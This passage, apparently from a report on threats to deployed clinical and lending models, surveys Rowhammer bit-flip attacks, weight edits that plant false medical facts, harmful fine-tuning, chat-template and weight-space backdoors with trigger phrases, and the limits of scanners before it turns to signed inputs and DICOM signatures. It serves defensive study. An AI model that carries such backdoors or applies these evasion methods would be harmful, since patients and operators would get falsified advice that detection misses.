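An 8-bit model keeps a few small blocks of numbers, called tensors, at higher precision, because rounding them to 8 bits would reduce accuracy. In image networks these are the biases, and in language models they are mostly normalisation weights, which keep the numbers passing between layers in a steady range. Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, found that the damage from bit flips concentrates in these tensors, and used that finding to build an attack called CoarseHammer.

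Inside a layer, the computer multiplies each 8-bit weight by an input, which is also a whole number, and adds the products to a 32-bit running total. Flipping one bit of a weight changes the weight by at most 128, so if the inputs run from 0 to 255, the total changes by at most 128 × 255 = 32,640. The bias is a 32-bit number added directly to the total, so flipping one of its bits changes the total by a power of two, from 1 up to 2^31, or about 2.1 billion. Flipping any of the bias's 17 highest bits therefore changes the total by more than the worst possible flip in a weight.

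The bias is also added to every output of its channel, whatever the image. The layer then forces the total back into the 8-bit range, so a channel with a badly damaged bias gives its highest or lowest possible output for every input. The size of the change depends on which bit flips, not on the bias's value, so an attacker does not need to know that value. Abumandour and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the model's structure, including the size and precision of each tensor, and cite earlier work in which a program on the same machine recovered this information.

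Quantisation, the conversion to low-precision numbers, protects against random bit flips because they nearly always hit an 8-bit number. These numbers made up between 90.3% and 99.8% of the stored bits in the six image and speech networks that the group tested, and over 99.96% in four language models. However, an attacker can aim at the few dangerous bits, as with the shared scale.

Abumandour and colleagues first tested this under ideal placement, which assumes every flip the attacker wants occurs. They flipped random bits within the high-precision tensors and counted a run as successful when accuracy fell to chance. For the image and speech networks, at least 89.8% of runs succeeded within 32 flips. For the language models, which have between 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters, at least 81.5% succeeded within 64. The median successful run needed 14 flips for ResNet50, the hardest image network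 to break, and 24 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, the hardest language model. Several smaller networks needed only two to four.

By contrast, 64 random flips across all the stored bits hardly changed median accuracy in five of the six image and speech networks, and no language model broke in more than 12.5% of runs. The exception was DS-CNN, a tiny network that recognises spoken commands. It keeps 9.7% of its bits at high precision, so random flips hit dangerous bits more often and broke it in 33.4% of runs.

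Changing the weights does not help the defender much. When the group kept training the six networks during the attack, the training altered up to 40.1% of the 8-bit weights, but four of the networks still fell to chance accuracy in every run. Continued training repaired some of the damage to the two largest, and ResNet50 fell to chance in only 44% of runs. Storing a Llama model's weights in roughly four bits instead of eight made no difference either. The attack succeeded in 96% of runs because the normalisation weights stayed at high precision.

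An attack that accepts many possible bits also works on memory with very few weak cells. Suppose an attacker has searched one gibibyte, or 262,144 pages of 4 kilobytes, in which one bit in 100 million can flip. The chance that some page has a weak cell at one exact position is about 0.26%. If any of 1,000 positions on a page will do, the expected number of suitable cells is 2.6, and the chance of finding at least one is about 93%. An attack that needs 28 exact bits has practically no chance. In simulations with memory this resistant, CoarseHammer succeeded in up to 84% of runs, depending on the model, while DeepHammer and two other earlier attacks never did. The gap was smaller when success meant losing only a tenth of the original accuracy, and DeepHammer did better than CoarseHammer in 4 of 24 comparisons.

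### CoarseHammer on a real machine

The group also ran the attack on a desktop computer with an Intel processor, current software and memory that had a built-in defence against Rowhammer. The attacker used 16 memory pages with known weak cells. The table gives the results for the nine models the group reports.

| Model | Task | Accuracy before | Median accuracy after | Chance accuracy | Average flips that hit a target tensor |
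|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet8 | Pictures in ten classes | 78.0% | 10.5% | 11.2% | 2.7 |
| ResNet18 | Pictures in ten classes | 95.9% | 9.3% | 11.2% | 11.7 |
| ResNet50 | Pictures in ten classes | 96.1% | 21.6% | 11.2% | 9.7 |
| MobileNetV1 | Whether a picture shows a person | 85.4% | 52.8% | 50% | 3.9 |
| DS-CNN | Spoken commands | 92.0% | 9.9% | 9.6% | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Multiple-choice exam questions | 60.4% | 25.0% | 25% | 66.9 |
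| Gemma-2-2B | Multiple-choice exam questions | 56.5% | 25.0% | 25% | 64.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Multiple-choice exam questions | 62.2% | 25.0% | 25% | 66.3 |
| Phi-4-Mini | Multiple-choice exam questions | 63.3% | 25.0% | 25% | 67.0 |

The language models received many more flips because their high-precision tensors fill whole pages of memory and are easier to hit. Small tensors are harder to hit, and with only four weak pages instead of 16, ResNet8 and DS-CNN received a flip in fewer than half of the attempts. Stray flips crashed the program in less than 3% of cases for the image and speech networks and never for the language models, so a crash would rarely warn the operator.

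These results come from a model running on a desktop processor, not a graphics card. The attack also requires the sensitive tensors to be in ordinary memory. Some specialised chips keep them on the chip itself, where Rowhammer does not reach.

### Sign flips and endless answers

The attacks on floating-point weights described above depend on making a number implausibly large. In *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025) broke models by reversing the signs of a few weights, which leaves their magnitudes unchanged. Two sign flips removed 99.8% of ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet. In 43 of 48 ImageNet models, ten flips removed more than 60% of the accuracy.

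The most damaging flips were in large weights near the start of the network. The early layers of an image network detect simple features such as edges. Reversing one large weight in an edge detector makes it respond to the wrong patterns, and the error passes through every later layer. A second flip in the same detector can partly cancel the first, so more flips do not always do more harm.

Some of the failures looked plausible. After one flip, a program that outlines objects in photographs still traced a dog accurately but mislabeled it. In a medical setting, a neat outline around a growth could make a reader more likely to trust a wrong label beside it.

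Flipping the signs of two weights reduced the language model Qwen3-30B's accuracy on 50 mathematics questions from 78% to zero. The smaller Qwen3-4B was harder to break. Flipping 30 signs in its early layers lowered its accuracy by only 2.3%, but 14 flips chosen from all its layers reduced it to zero. The attack needs no sample data, but the attacker must be able to write to the stored weights, for example through Rowhammer or malicious software.

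Attackers can also make a model unusable while leaving its answers mostly sensible. Lin, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack*, studied mixture-of-experts language models, which send each piece of text through a few of many small subnetworks called experts. Certain experts strongly influence when an answer ends. Flipping bits in the part of the model that selects experts stopped it from using those experts, so answers often ran on to the length limit, in the worst case at 87 times their normal length. Customers who pay by length would pay much more, and a program that waits for a verdict might never receive one.

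### Random faults

The evidence on accidental memory faults is more reassuring, at least for integer weights. Yao and colleagues found that a single random bit flip in an 8-bit network had no visible effect 99% of the time. Galil and colleagues flipped up to 100,000 random sign bits in image classifiers, often with little loss. Language models lost somewhat more, perhaps because each word they produce depends on the words before it. Qwen3-30B dropped from 78% to 70% after 27 random sign flips.

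A second bit flip in the same weight does little extra damage. *Not All Errors Are Equal* put one random flip, then two, into a single weight of a language model. The average score over 13 tests was 64.0 with one flip and 61.9 with two.

Random bit flips still occasionally break a model. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) ran 500 trials on a small 8-bit language model, each flipping about three in every 10,000 weight bits at random. Most trials left the model close to normal, but 26 made it nearly useless at predicting text. The paper traced failures of this kind to individual bits. An operator who tests only a handful of simulated faults could easily miss the one trial in 20 that breaks the model and conclude that it is safe.

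Floating-point models are much less tolerant of bit flips. Hong and colleagues used records of real flips from 12 memory set-ups to simulate an attacker with no control over where flips land. They made 25 attempts with each set-up on a 32-bit image classifier. On average, 15.6 of the 25 removed more than a tenth of the model's accuracy, ranging from 24 on the memory with the most weak cells to 1 on the memory with the fewest. Galil and colleagues found that one random flip in the top exponent bit of a weight could take Qwen3-30B from 78% to 6%. Converting a clinic's model to 8-bit integers is therefore a sensible precaution against failing memory, but it should not count as a defence against an attacker.

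### How realistic these attacks are

The main obstacle to a Rowhammer attack is getting a program onto the right machine. If a clinic runs its model on its own computer, an outsider has to break in first. An intruder who gains administrator rights can edit the model file and does not need Rowhammer. The attack matters more when the intruder controls only an ordinary account that cannot change the model or the patient records.

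Shared cloud machines make the first step easier because an attacker can rent time on them. GPUHammer works when customers take turns on one graphics card and their data stay in the same memory. Lin and colleagues note that it fails if the provider gives each customer a whole card or a separate part of its memory. A lender that rents computing power can ask which arrangement the provider uses.

Whether bits flip also depends on the hardware. GPUHammer caused no flips on the two other NVIDIA cards tested, an A100 and an RTX 3080. Lin and colleagues add that newer cards, such as the H100 and RTX 5090, have built-in error correction that probably hides single flips. However, they tested very few cards, and chips of the same type can differ. The peer reviewers of *GPUBreach* (2026), an attack that uses flips to take control of a computer, similarly pointed out that it had demonstrated real flips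 on only one card. GPUHammer also required the A6000's optional error correction to be off, which is the default setting. GPUThor has since caused errors that this correction cannot repair.

All these results come from simulations or from machines that researchers owned or rented, and none of the experiments targeted a working clinic or lender. The results show that the attacks are feasible, but not how often criminals attempt them. Real cases could also be hard to recognise, because restarting a misbehaving system reloads the intact file, which repairs the damage and destroys the evidence. The operator might then log the incident as a hardware fault.

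## Edited weights that change only chosen verdicts

An attacker who wants one loan approved has good reason to keep the lender's model accurate on every other application, because mistakes attract attention. Suppose the model also has a feature that is 1 if the application came through a particular broker and 0 otherwise. The approved weight on this feature is 0, so the broker makes no difference. If an intruder raises the weight to 3, the applicant who scored −0.3 scores 2.7 by applying through that broker and gets the loan. Scores for applications that don't come through the broker stay exactly the same, because the extra term is 3 × 0.

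If the broker handles 2 of the lender's 10,000 applications, the edit changes at most two verdicts, a flip rate of 0.02%. Accuracy measured on 1,000 cases varies by about a percentage point from sample to sample by chance. If none of the lender's test cases came through the broker, the edit does not change the measured accuracy at all, however precisely it is measured.

This edit is a backdoor, with the broker as its trigger. Researchers usually describe a backdoor by its attack success rate (the share of triggered cases that get the attacker's verdict) and its clean accuracy (the model's accuracy on cases without the trigger). *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a language model that names capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong one. After further training on altered examples, the model agrees with the user's wrong suggestion whenever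 an arbitrary phrase precedes the question, while its clean accuracy stays at about 0.88.

These two numbers can still be misleading. If someone edits the eye clinic's model to never refer anybody, every patient with the trigger gets the attacker's verdict, so the success rate is 100%, while accuracy stays at the 90% that any such model achieves at this clinic. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026) therefore adds a false positive rate, the share of ordinary cases that wrongly get the attacker's verdict. Here it would be 100%, which shows that the edit also affects patients without the trigger.

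### Planting false medical facts

In an early demonstration, *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) planted false claims in four openly available language models with 6 to 8 billion parameters by changing a single layer, about 1.1% of the weights.

The layer works roughly like a lookup table. Text about insulin produces a list of numbers k, called the key, and the weights W turn it into another list, v = Wk, which steers the model towards saying that insulin treats high blood sugar. The edit changes W so that the same key produces a different value, v′. In the simplest version of such an edit, the output for any other key q changes by

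(v′ − v) × (k·q)/(k·k)

A reworded question about insulin produces a key close to k, so the fraction is close to 1 and the answer changes too. A question about broken bones produces a key that has little in common with k, so the fraction is close to 0 and the answer stays the same. The broker's weight worked the same way, except that the only possible values were 1 and 0.

Han and colleagues tested edits that planted 1,025 false claims, such as that insulin treats low blood sugar. On average, the edits made the false completion of a sentence much more likely and the true one less likely, even when the researchers reworded the sentence. The effect also spread to related questions. After an edit that presented nitroprusside, a blood-pressure drug, as a treatment for high blood sugar, one model confidently repeated the claim in several other contexts. Across the whole test set, the models' free-text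 answers moved closer in meaning to the planted claims.

The group checked for side effects with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, and found no change. Perplexity is an average over text on many subjects, so one false fact about insulin would be unlikely to change it.

In a further test, they wrote 1,048 false statements related to questions from the US medical licensing exam and used them to alter Llama 3 8B. The altered model's answers differed from the original model's 36.0% of the time. This flip rate includes any answers that changed from wrong to right or from one wrong option to another. They acknowledge that their controlled set of facts may not represent real medical questions and that the results may not apply to models with more than 10 billion parameters.

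Later work measures more precisely how far an edit spreads. In *EditRisk-Bench*, Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026) planted false facts on many subjects in three models of similar size. The table shows the results for ROME, a well-known editing method that changes weights in one layer. Arrows point from the value before the edit to the value after it.

| Measure | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
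|---|---|---|---|
| Planted answer to the edited question | 22% → 99% | 24% → 87% | 21% → 99% |
| Planted answer to closely related questions | 22% → 58% | 26% → 54% | 22% → 56% |
| Answers to unrelated questions that stayed the same | 42% | 50% | 41% |
| Correct use of planted facts in questions with several steps | 16% → 21% | 22% → 24% | 17% → 18% |

The planted fact changed the model's answers to only about half of the closely related questions and had little effect on questions that required combining several facts. A model might therefore answer that insulin treats low blood sugar but still choose the right drug for a patient whose case requires several steps of reasoning. This makes the attack less reliable but also harder to notice, because the model's answers contradict each other only occasionally.

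The third row shows that in two of the three models, the edits changed more than half of the answers that should have stayed the same, even though perplexity was unchanged. Scores on general tests hardly changed either. After ROME had planted false facts in Llama 3 8B, the model's score on a set of yes-or-no questions fell from 62.2% to 61.1%, and its score on mathematics problems stayed at 99.6%. An operator therefore has a better chance of finding an edit by asking detailed questions about the subjects that matter, such as drug doses, than by running a general benchmark.

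### Finding and reversing an edited fact

Mao and colleagues also trained a small classifier to recognise edited facts from a model's answers and internal signals. It was accurate on the editing methods in its training data but did not generalise well to new ones. *Position* (2025) points out that such classifiers can check only the answers to questions someone asks. A hospital would have to ask about the affected drug before the classifier could flag the answer.

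*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by examining the changed weights. Its methods recovered the planted answer with up to 99% accuracy without knowing which question the attacker had targeted, and could reverse edits without further training. *The Tokens Remember* (2026) describes a method that needs only the edited model and a question. Language models process text in pieces called tokens, and splitting the same question into unusual pieces can bring back the answer from before the edit. If the usual and unusual splits produce different answers, someone has probably changed the fact.

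Mao and colleagues are more pessimistic and consider weight edits hard to undo without the original model. The disagreement matters little to operators who kept a clean copy of the model file, because reinstalling it removes every edit.

### Fine-tuning on harmful advice

Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new examples, is a cruder way to change its behaviour than editing its weights directly. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), inserting a behaviour this way generally takes orders of magnitude more examples. But fine-tuning also works on commercial models whose weights customers never see, because providers sell it as a service.

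In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) used 1,200 real hospital notes to test models on three tasks: advising on COVID-19 vaccination, prescribing drugs and recommending diagnostic tests. For each note they generated a normal answer and a harmful one, which argued against the vaccine, prescribed ibuprofen with the blood thinner warfarin (a combination that can cause serious bleeding) or ordered unnecessary scans. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on normal answers to 1,000 notes and another on harmful answers, then tested both on the remaining 200. The table shows how often two of the models made each recommendation.

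| Recommendation | GPT-4o, normal answers | GPT-4o, harmful answers | Llama 3.3 70B, normal answers | Llama 3.3 70B, harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | 99.5% | 20.4% | 100% | 12.9% |
| Dangerous drug combination | 0.5% | 60.2% | 5.5% | 94.5% |
| Ultrasound | 49.5% | 97.0% | 36.3% | 100% |
| CT scan | 75.0% | 92.0% | 73.6% | 97.0% |
| X-ray | 71.5% | 98.0% | 87.6% | 100% |
| MRI scan | 45.5% | 97.0% | 46.8% | 98.0% |

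The altered models also wrote plausible reasons for their advice. Some of the advice was plainly dangerous, such as ibuprofen for patients with kidney disease and MRI scans for unconscious patients with pacemakers.

Yang and colleagues slightly overstate how little the attack affects general medical ability. They conclude that it has almost no effect because the altered GPT-4o models scored about the same as the normal ones on three sets of medical questions. However, the model trained to argue against vaccines scored 69.9% on one set, compared with 73.6% for its normal counterpart, and the standard errors of about 0.7 points are too small to explain the gap. On another set, the model trained to prescribe the dangerous combination lost 6.5 points. An operator would still struggle to use these differences to detect tampering, because the three normally trained models differed from each other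 by up to 6.1 points on that second set, so a lower score alone would not be proof.

A hospital could have caught these attacks with a much simpler check, counting its vaccine recommendations. The attacks had no trigger and affected nearly every patient, so the count would have collapsed. A more careful attacker could train the model to give harmful advice only about patients with some rare characteristic, which would barely change the count.

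The harmful training also left signs in the weights. This fine-tuning stores its changes in small added matrices called adapters, and in Llama 3.3 70B the largest adapter values grew with the share of harmful examples. But Yang and colleagues note that nobody can tell whether a model's values are unusually large without a normally trained model for comparison. Shrinking the large values reduced the attack's success on X-rays from 100% to 72% but was less effective on other tasks.

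Rewording the questions lowered the attack's success rate by an average of 43 percentage points for GPT-4o and 17 for Llama 3.3 70B. An attacker who expects this check can prepare for it, because when the researchers included reworded questions in the harmful training, the reduction nearly disappeared for Llama and shrank to about 10 points for GPT-4o.

### Backdoors in models that anyone can download

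The attacks on medical facts change an answer for everyone who asks about the subject, whereas a backdoor changes it only when the trigger is present. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) tried to write backdoors directly into the weights of 18 language models with between 124 million and 31 billion parameters. The attacker must be able to read and change the full weights file before the victim installs it, but does not need the victim's data or access to the running system. Tanveer's examples of such attackers are a malicious maintainer, someone who has hijacked a publisher's account, and someone who intercepts the file between a download site and the user.

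The aim of most tests was to make the model produce a short marker word when a trigger appeared. Eight of the 18 models did so with the initial settings, two more did with larger changes to the weights, and another did with three of the four triggers tried. Some of the remaining experiments were incomplete, so the failures do not show that those models are resistant.

The least noticeable edit was to Phi-2, a model with 2.78 billion parameters. It took five and a half minutes and changed roughly 5,600 parameters, or about 0.0002% of them. Tanveer compared the edited model with the original on eight fixed texts, and both predicted the same next word at every position. Eight texts are a small sample, and the test did not compare complete answers.

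Tanveer compared six edited models with their originals, and only Phi-2 stayed within the study's limit for changes in ordinary behaviour. The edit to Phi-4-mini raised its perplexity from 33 to 10,894, which would make it useless for ordinary text. At least with this method, the difficult part of such an attack is evidently preserving the model's other behaviour.

An inspector with a clean copy of the model could easily find the Phi-2 edit. Tanveer measured how much each row of weights had changed and flagged any row more than 3 standard deviations above the average. The most altered row in Phi-2 was 226 above. Nine completed attempts to make the edits less conspicuous all failed to produce the full target output. But a harmless fine-tune of another model was also flagged, with a maximum of 14.1, close to the 14.6 for a version backdoored through poisoned training data. The comparison can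 show which weights changed, but a person still has to find out why.

Without a clean copy, detection was much less useful. Tanveer built a scanner that feeds a model rare tokens, looks for suspicious output and labels the file "backdoored", "suspicious" or "clean". In a test on 22 files, it labelled four of the five backdoored ones correctly. It labelled the fifth and all 17 clean files "suspicious", so an operator could not have used the labels to tell them apart. Tanveer had refined the scanner's rules on these files, so it may do worse on others.

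The scanner gives its strongest label only when the output looks like an attempt to act, such as a request to start a program. When Tanveer tested a model with a backdoor that produced other text, the scanner labeled it only "suspicious". A loan model that learned to answer "approve" whenever it saw a certain phrase would probably get the same label as a clean model.

Other researchers are designing backdoors to escape inspection. The method in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) lowered one image classifier's accuracy from 97.5% to 97.3%. On a harder set of 43 kinds of traffic sign, the trigger worked 70.8% to 75.0% of the time, depending on the model. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) reports a high success rate under every defence tested, with minimal loss of accuracy. An operator with a trusted fingerprint of the original file can still detect these edits.

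### One changed bit

An attacker who cannot write to the model file may still be able to plant a backdoor in memory. *TBT* (2019) was the first work to do this to a model already in use, and it needed several bit flips. In 2025, researchers reduced the number to one. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) attacked image classifiers with full-precision weights. On average, the trigger worked 99.6% of the time and accuracy on ordinary images fell by 0.06%. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip*, which covers quantised models, reports an average trigger success of 98.9% and an average accuracy loss of 0.0%.

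The single flips that made models collapse would be obvious to anyone who looked at the results, but edits that change only chosen verdicts would not be. According to Johnivan (2025), in *AI Security Threat OneFlip Could Make Medical Devices, Self-Driving Cars Vulnerable*, nobody had seen the full-precision attack used outside research as of August 2025.

### Changes to the files around the weights

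An attacker can also change verdicts by editing parts of the model artefact other than the weights. Suppose the lender's software divides income in dollars by 1,000 before passing it to the model. If someone changes the divisor to 800, an income of $2,000 becomes 2.5 instead of 2, and the applicant's score rises from −0.3 to 0.1. Raising the weight on income from 0.8 to 1.0 would have the same effect, but here the weights file is unchanged. This edit is fairly easy to notice because it raises the score of every applicant with an income, which increases the approval rate.

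Changing the order of the labels can be harder to notice. A classifier's outputs are numbered, and a separate file gives each number a name. Swapping the two names in the eye clinic's file would reverse every verdict, and staff would soon notice. But if a hospital model sorts letters among 40 departments, and two of them each receive 0.5% of the letters, swapping those two names would misdirect at most 1% of letters and lower accuracy by at most one percentage point.

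One such file is a language model's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. *ByteMark* (2026) tested programs that detect hidden statistical marks in machine-written text. Replacing only the detector's tokenizer, with the texts unchanged, caused most of the methods to largely stop recognising the marks. This was a compatibility test with no attacker involved, but replacing the file deliberately would have the same effect.

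Many systems also add fixed, hidden instructions to every question. Yang and colleagues added one harmful sentence to these instructions and left the weights unchanged. GPT-4o's vaccine recommendations fell from 88.1% to 6.5%, and the share of its answers containing the dangerous drug combination rose from 1.0% to 61.2%. Fine-tuning the same model on 1,000 harmful answers had about the same effect. An intruder who can edit one text setting may therefore do as much damage as one who can retrain the model.

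A chat template can restrict this kind of change to chosen cases. Many language models come with one, a small program that puts the conversation into the format the model expects. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, altered the templates of 18 models so that a trigger phrase in the user's question added a hidden instruction to give plausible wrong answers. They then asked each model 500 factual questions under each of four conditions: the original and altered templates, each with and without the trigger.

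Average accuracy was 89.6% with the original template and no trigger, and fell to 14.8% with the altered template and the trigger. With only the altered template or only the trigger, it stayed within about 1.7 percentage points of the original on average. The wrong answers were fluent and close to the truth. For example, one model gave doctor instead of priest as the profession Nikola Tesla's father had wanted for him.

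Without the trigger, the altered template gives the model exactly the same text as the original, so test questions that lack the trigger can't reveal the edit, however many an operator asks. The trigger in this experiment was "please answer precisely", a phrase that a doctor or loan officer might well type without the attacker's involvement.

The altered files also passed every automated security scan on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing such models. The file format that Fogel and colleagues studied stores the template and weights together, so comparing the whole file with a trusted original would reveal the change. However, volunteers produce many of these files by compressing the developer's release, and a compressed file never matches the one the developer published.

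## Signed inputs and tamper-evident records

An intact model file does not protect a patient whose record an intruder has edited. If the camera signed each photograph, the clinic's software could detect an edited one before the model reads it. The signature would have to cover more than the picture for the software to detect a swapped photograph as well.

### From a measurement to a checked input

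Suppose a glucose meter sends a reading of 180 mg/dL for patient 12. Before signing the message, the meter has to turn it into a fixed sequence of bytes. The numbers 180 and 180.0 mean the same to a doctor but have different hashes, so if the phone relaying the message rewrites one as the other, a correct reading will fail the signature check.

The opposite mistake, encoding two different messages identically, is more dangerous. If the meter joins the patient number to the reading, patient 12 with a reading of 180 becomes "12180", and so does patient 121 with a reading of 80. The same signature fits both messages, so an attacker could pass off one person's high reading as another person's normal one. Storing each field's name and length along with its value removes the ambiguity.

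The meter then hashes the bytes, for example with SHA-256, and signs the hash with its private key. It sends the reading with the signature and a certificate, a file in which a trusted authority vouches that a public key belongs to this meter. The receiving software stores all three.

Just before the model runs, the program that calls it rebuilds the bytes from the stored record, hashes them and checks the signature with the public key. Checking only when the message arrives would miss later edits in the database. The program should then pass the checked record straight to the model, because an intruder could otherwise swap the record between the check and its use. The program also has to check a photograph before cropping or shrinking it, since the signature matches only the original.

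Someone has to decide in advance what happens when a check fails. If the software refuses to give a verdict, an attacker can block referrals by damaging signatures. If it shows a warning and carries on, staff may learn to ignore the warning. An eye clinic can take another photograph, but an insulin pump needs a safe default, such as the patient's usual background dose, for the minutes until a good reading arrives.

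### What the signature has to cover

Suppose the camera signs only the picture. Patient 1041 has diabetic eye damage and patient 2093 does not. An intruder copies 2093's photograph, with its signature, into 1041's record. The signature still verifies because the pixels are unchanged, and the model's verdict for 1041 is "do not refer". The intruder could also replace 1041's current photograph with one taken three years ago, before the disease developed. This is a replay attack, in which someone sends an old, validly signed message again as if it were new.

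If the signed data includes the patient's number and the time, the software can detect that an intruder has moved patient 2093's signed bundle into patient 1041's case. The signature is still valid because the whole bundle was moved, but the signed number doesn't match the case, and the intruder can't change that number without breaking the signature. Each signed field is useful only if the software compares it with information from another source.

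| Signed field | What an attacker could do if the signature left it out | What the software compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Edit the picture or reading | The hash in the signature |
| Patient identity | File one patient's scan under another | The patient whose case the model is deciding |
| Time | Resubmit a scan from before the illness | The date of the appointment |
| Device | Pass off a picture from a camera that the model's developer never tested | The list of approved cameras |
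| Sequence number | Repeat or delete a recent reading | The last number received from that device |

A timestamp can't replace the sequence number. If a phone accepts any reading less than ten minutes old, it may accept the same one twice. With numbered readings, the phone can detect a repeat when 502 arrives twice and a missing reading when 504 follows 502. The FDA's guidance for manufacturers, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), recommends protecting critical communications against replay and suggests methods such as a nonce, an arbitrary number used in only one message.

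A lender could similarly ask a credit bureau to sign each report, with the applicant's identity and the date as part of the signed content. But an income that the applicant types into a form has no independent source to sign it. Signatures could also supply the source labels that the Provenance Gate depends on, because an assessor's signed entry identifies its author.

### Signatures on medical images

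DICOM (Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine) is the international standard for storing and sending medical images. A DICOM file contains the image and a header with fields such as the patient's name, the date and the type of scanner. Since 2001 the standard has allowed a signer to embed a signature and certificate in the header.

The signer chooses which fields to sign, and the file lists them. DICOM (2025), a proposal to update the standard's wording, describes how software builds the bytes to be signed. For an ordinary field, the software writes a numeric tag, the data type, the length and the value, taking fields in the order they appear. The rules leave out some values that may change without tampering, such as the total length of a group of fields. The proposal also warns that certain compressed formats let software divide the picture data differently, which could invalidate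 the signature on an unchanged picture, just as writing 180 as 180.0 could for an unchanged number.

DICOM has four signature profiles, or sets of rules. The Base profile specifies the cryptography, and the other three add rules on which fields to sign. A Creator signature comes from the system that made the image. The fields it must cover under DICOM's *Security and System Management Profiles* (2024) include the pixels, the equipment details, the creation time if the file records one, and unique identifiers for the image, series and examination.

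The standard does not require a Creator signature to cover the patient's name and number, though a manufacturer may include them. If a signature covers only the required fields, an intruder could take patient 2093's signed photograph and change the name and number in the header to those of patient 1041 without invalidating the signature. The examination identifier would still belong to 2093's visit, so software that looked it up in the appointment system could catch the swap, unless the intruder had altered that system too.

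An Authorization signature comes from the technician or physician who approves the image. DICOM's *Security and System Management Profiles* (2026), a later edition, requires it to cover every field that this person could verify, such as the values on the screen. It therefore protects the patient's name if the software displays it, but its minimum list does not specifically include the equipment details. A hospital that wants the name and the equipment details signed could require both kinds of signature, or ask its suppliers to sign more than the minimum. The fourth profile is for structured reports, which record findings in a standard form.

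Signing each image separately does not reveal a missing one. A CT scan is a stack of slices, often in separate files, and if someone deletes the slice that shows a tumour, the signatures on the others remain valid. DICOM's *Explanatory Information* (2024) describes a remedy in which the archive waits for the complete examination, then signs a list of secure references to everything in it. A missing or substituted slice would not match the list, though the list can cover only what reached the archive.

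### Old hash functions

DICOM's 2026 text still permits signers to use MD5, SHA-1 and RIPEMD-160, along with the newer SHA-2 family, which includes SHA-256. It includes a note that MD5's inventors do not recommend it. An ordinary computer can now produce two files with the same MD5 hash in seconds, and in 2017 a team did the same for SHA-1 with far more computing power.

An attacker can exploit this weakness only by preparing both files before either is signed. Nobody knows a practical way to alter an existing scan to match a hash that has already been signed, so an intruder who reaches the archive later cannot exploit the weakness. Malicious software that handles an image before signing could show a physician a scan with a visible tumour, obtain a signature, and later substitute a tumour-free version, prepared in advance, for which the same signature is valid.

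The March 2026 version of *Cryptography Update for Digital Signature and Media Storage Security*, drafted by Zhang, Ge and colleagues in the DICOM committee's security group, would add eight signature profiles that exclude SHA-1 and support newer methods. Manufacturers could still use the old profiles, even for new signatures, so a hospital would have to ask for the new ones when it buys equipment. The draft postpones quantum-resistant signatures, although the NSA guidance already recommends them.

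### Why hospitals rarely use signatures

Evidence on how often hospitals sign images comes from experts' accounts, because surveys of imaging systems have counted other protections. According to Eichelberg, Kleber and Kämmerer (2020), in *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging*, very few imaging machines could apply signatures almost two decades after DICOM introduced them. Hospitals had little reason to demand the feature while most of their other equipment lacked it, so manufacturers had little reason to offer it. Every device would also need a certificate that was regularly renewed, and no widely accepted standard automated this for imaging networks.

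In his talk *Medical Image Integrity Issues*, Clunie, the editor of the DICOM standard, similarly says that reliable storage and transmission are "usually deemed sufficient in practice" and that integrity checks such as hashes and signatures are "unusual, unnecessary, expensive". Reliable storage and transmission are reasonable protection against accidents. But he also notes that insiders carry out many attacks, and reliable storage will preserve an insider's edit as faithfully as it would the original.

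When only some images are signed, signatures give little protection, because an attacker can delete them. As Eichelberg and colleagues point out, the altered image then looks like the many images that were never signed. DICOM's 2026 rules for software that handles signatures require it to check them "wherever possible", but it cannot check a signature that has been deleted.

DCMTK, a widely used open-source imaging toolkit, has a documented setting that rejects unsigned images. However, the setting does not check which profile a signature follows, so a signature that covers only a few unimportant fields might pass. A hospital where most machines can't sign images could not turn the setting on. It could instead keep a list of the machines that do sign and reject unsigned images labeled as coming from them, though an intruder might then change the machine name in the image as well.

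### Imaging servers open to the internet

Many hospitals have not yet adopted much simpler protections. In *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare*, Huq and Alves analysed November and December 2025 data from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and found 3,627 DICOM servers in more than 100 countries that anyone could reach over the internet. A third were in the United States. Huq and Alves could identify 334 of the organisations, and The HIPAA Journal's *Healthcare Organizations Exposing Patient Data Via Poorly Secured DICOM Servers* reports that 231 of these were healthcare organisations.

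Only five of the 3,627 exposed servers (0.14%) used the port reserved for encrypted DICOM connections, which the standard has offered for over two decades. Encryption can run on other ports, so the number using it may be slightly higher. DICOM machines also identify themselves by name, and a server can refuse unfamiliar names. However, 99.56% of the servers accepted a generic default name, which suggests that only about 16 were checking. Checking names is a weak protection because names are not secret, and an attacker can use any accepted name they learn.

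Huq and Alves examined the search engine's records but did not test the servers, so they do not know how many would let a stranger replace a scan. They warn that attackers could upload modified images with DICOM's ordinary storage command. The situation has not improved much since 2023, when an earlier study they cite found more than 3,800 exposed servers. The new count includes only exposed servers, so it does not describe the average hospital.

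### Hash chains and Merkle trees

A signature protects one record, but an intruder may also delete or reorder records. A hash chain protects the whole log by computing each record's hash from its own content and the previous record's hash.

In a toy example of the effect, the chain starts with 5. Each new link is the previous link multiplied by 3, plus the next glucose reading, keeping only the last two digits. The table shows the links for three readings, and the links an auditor computes after someone changes the first reading from 90 to 250.

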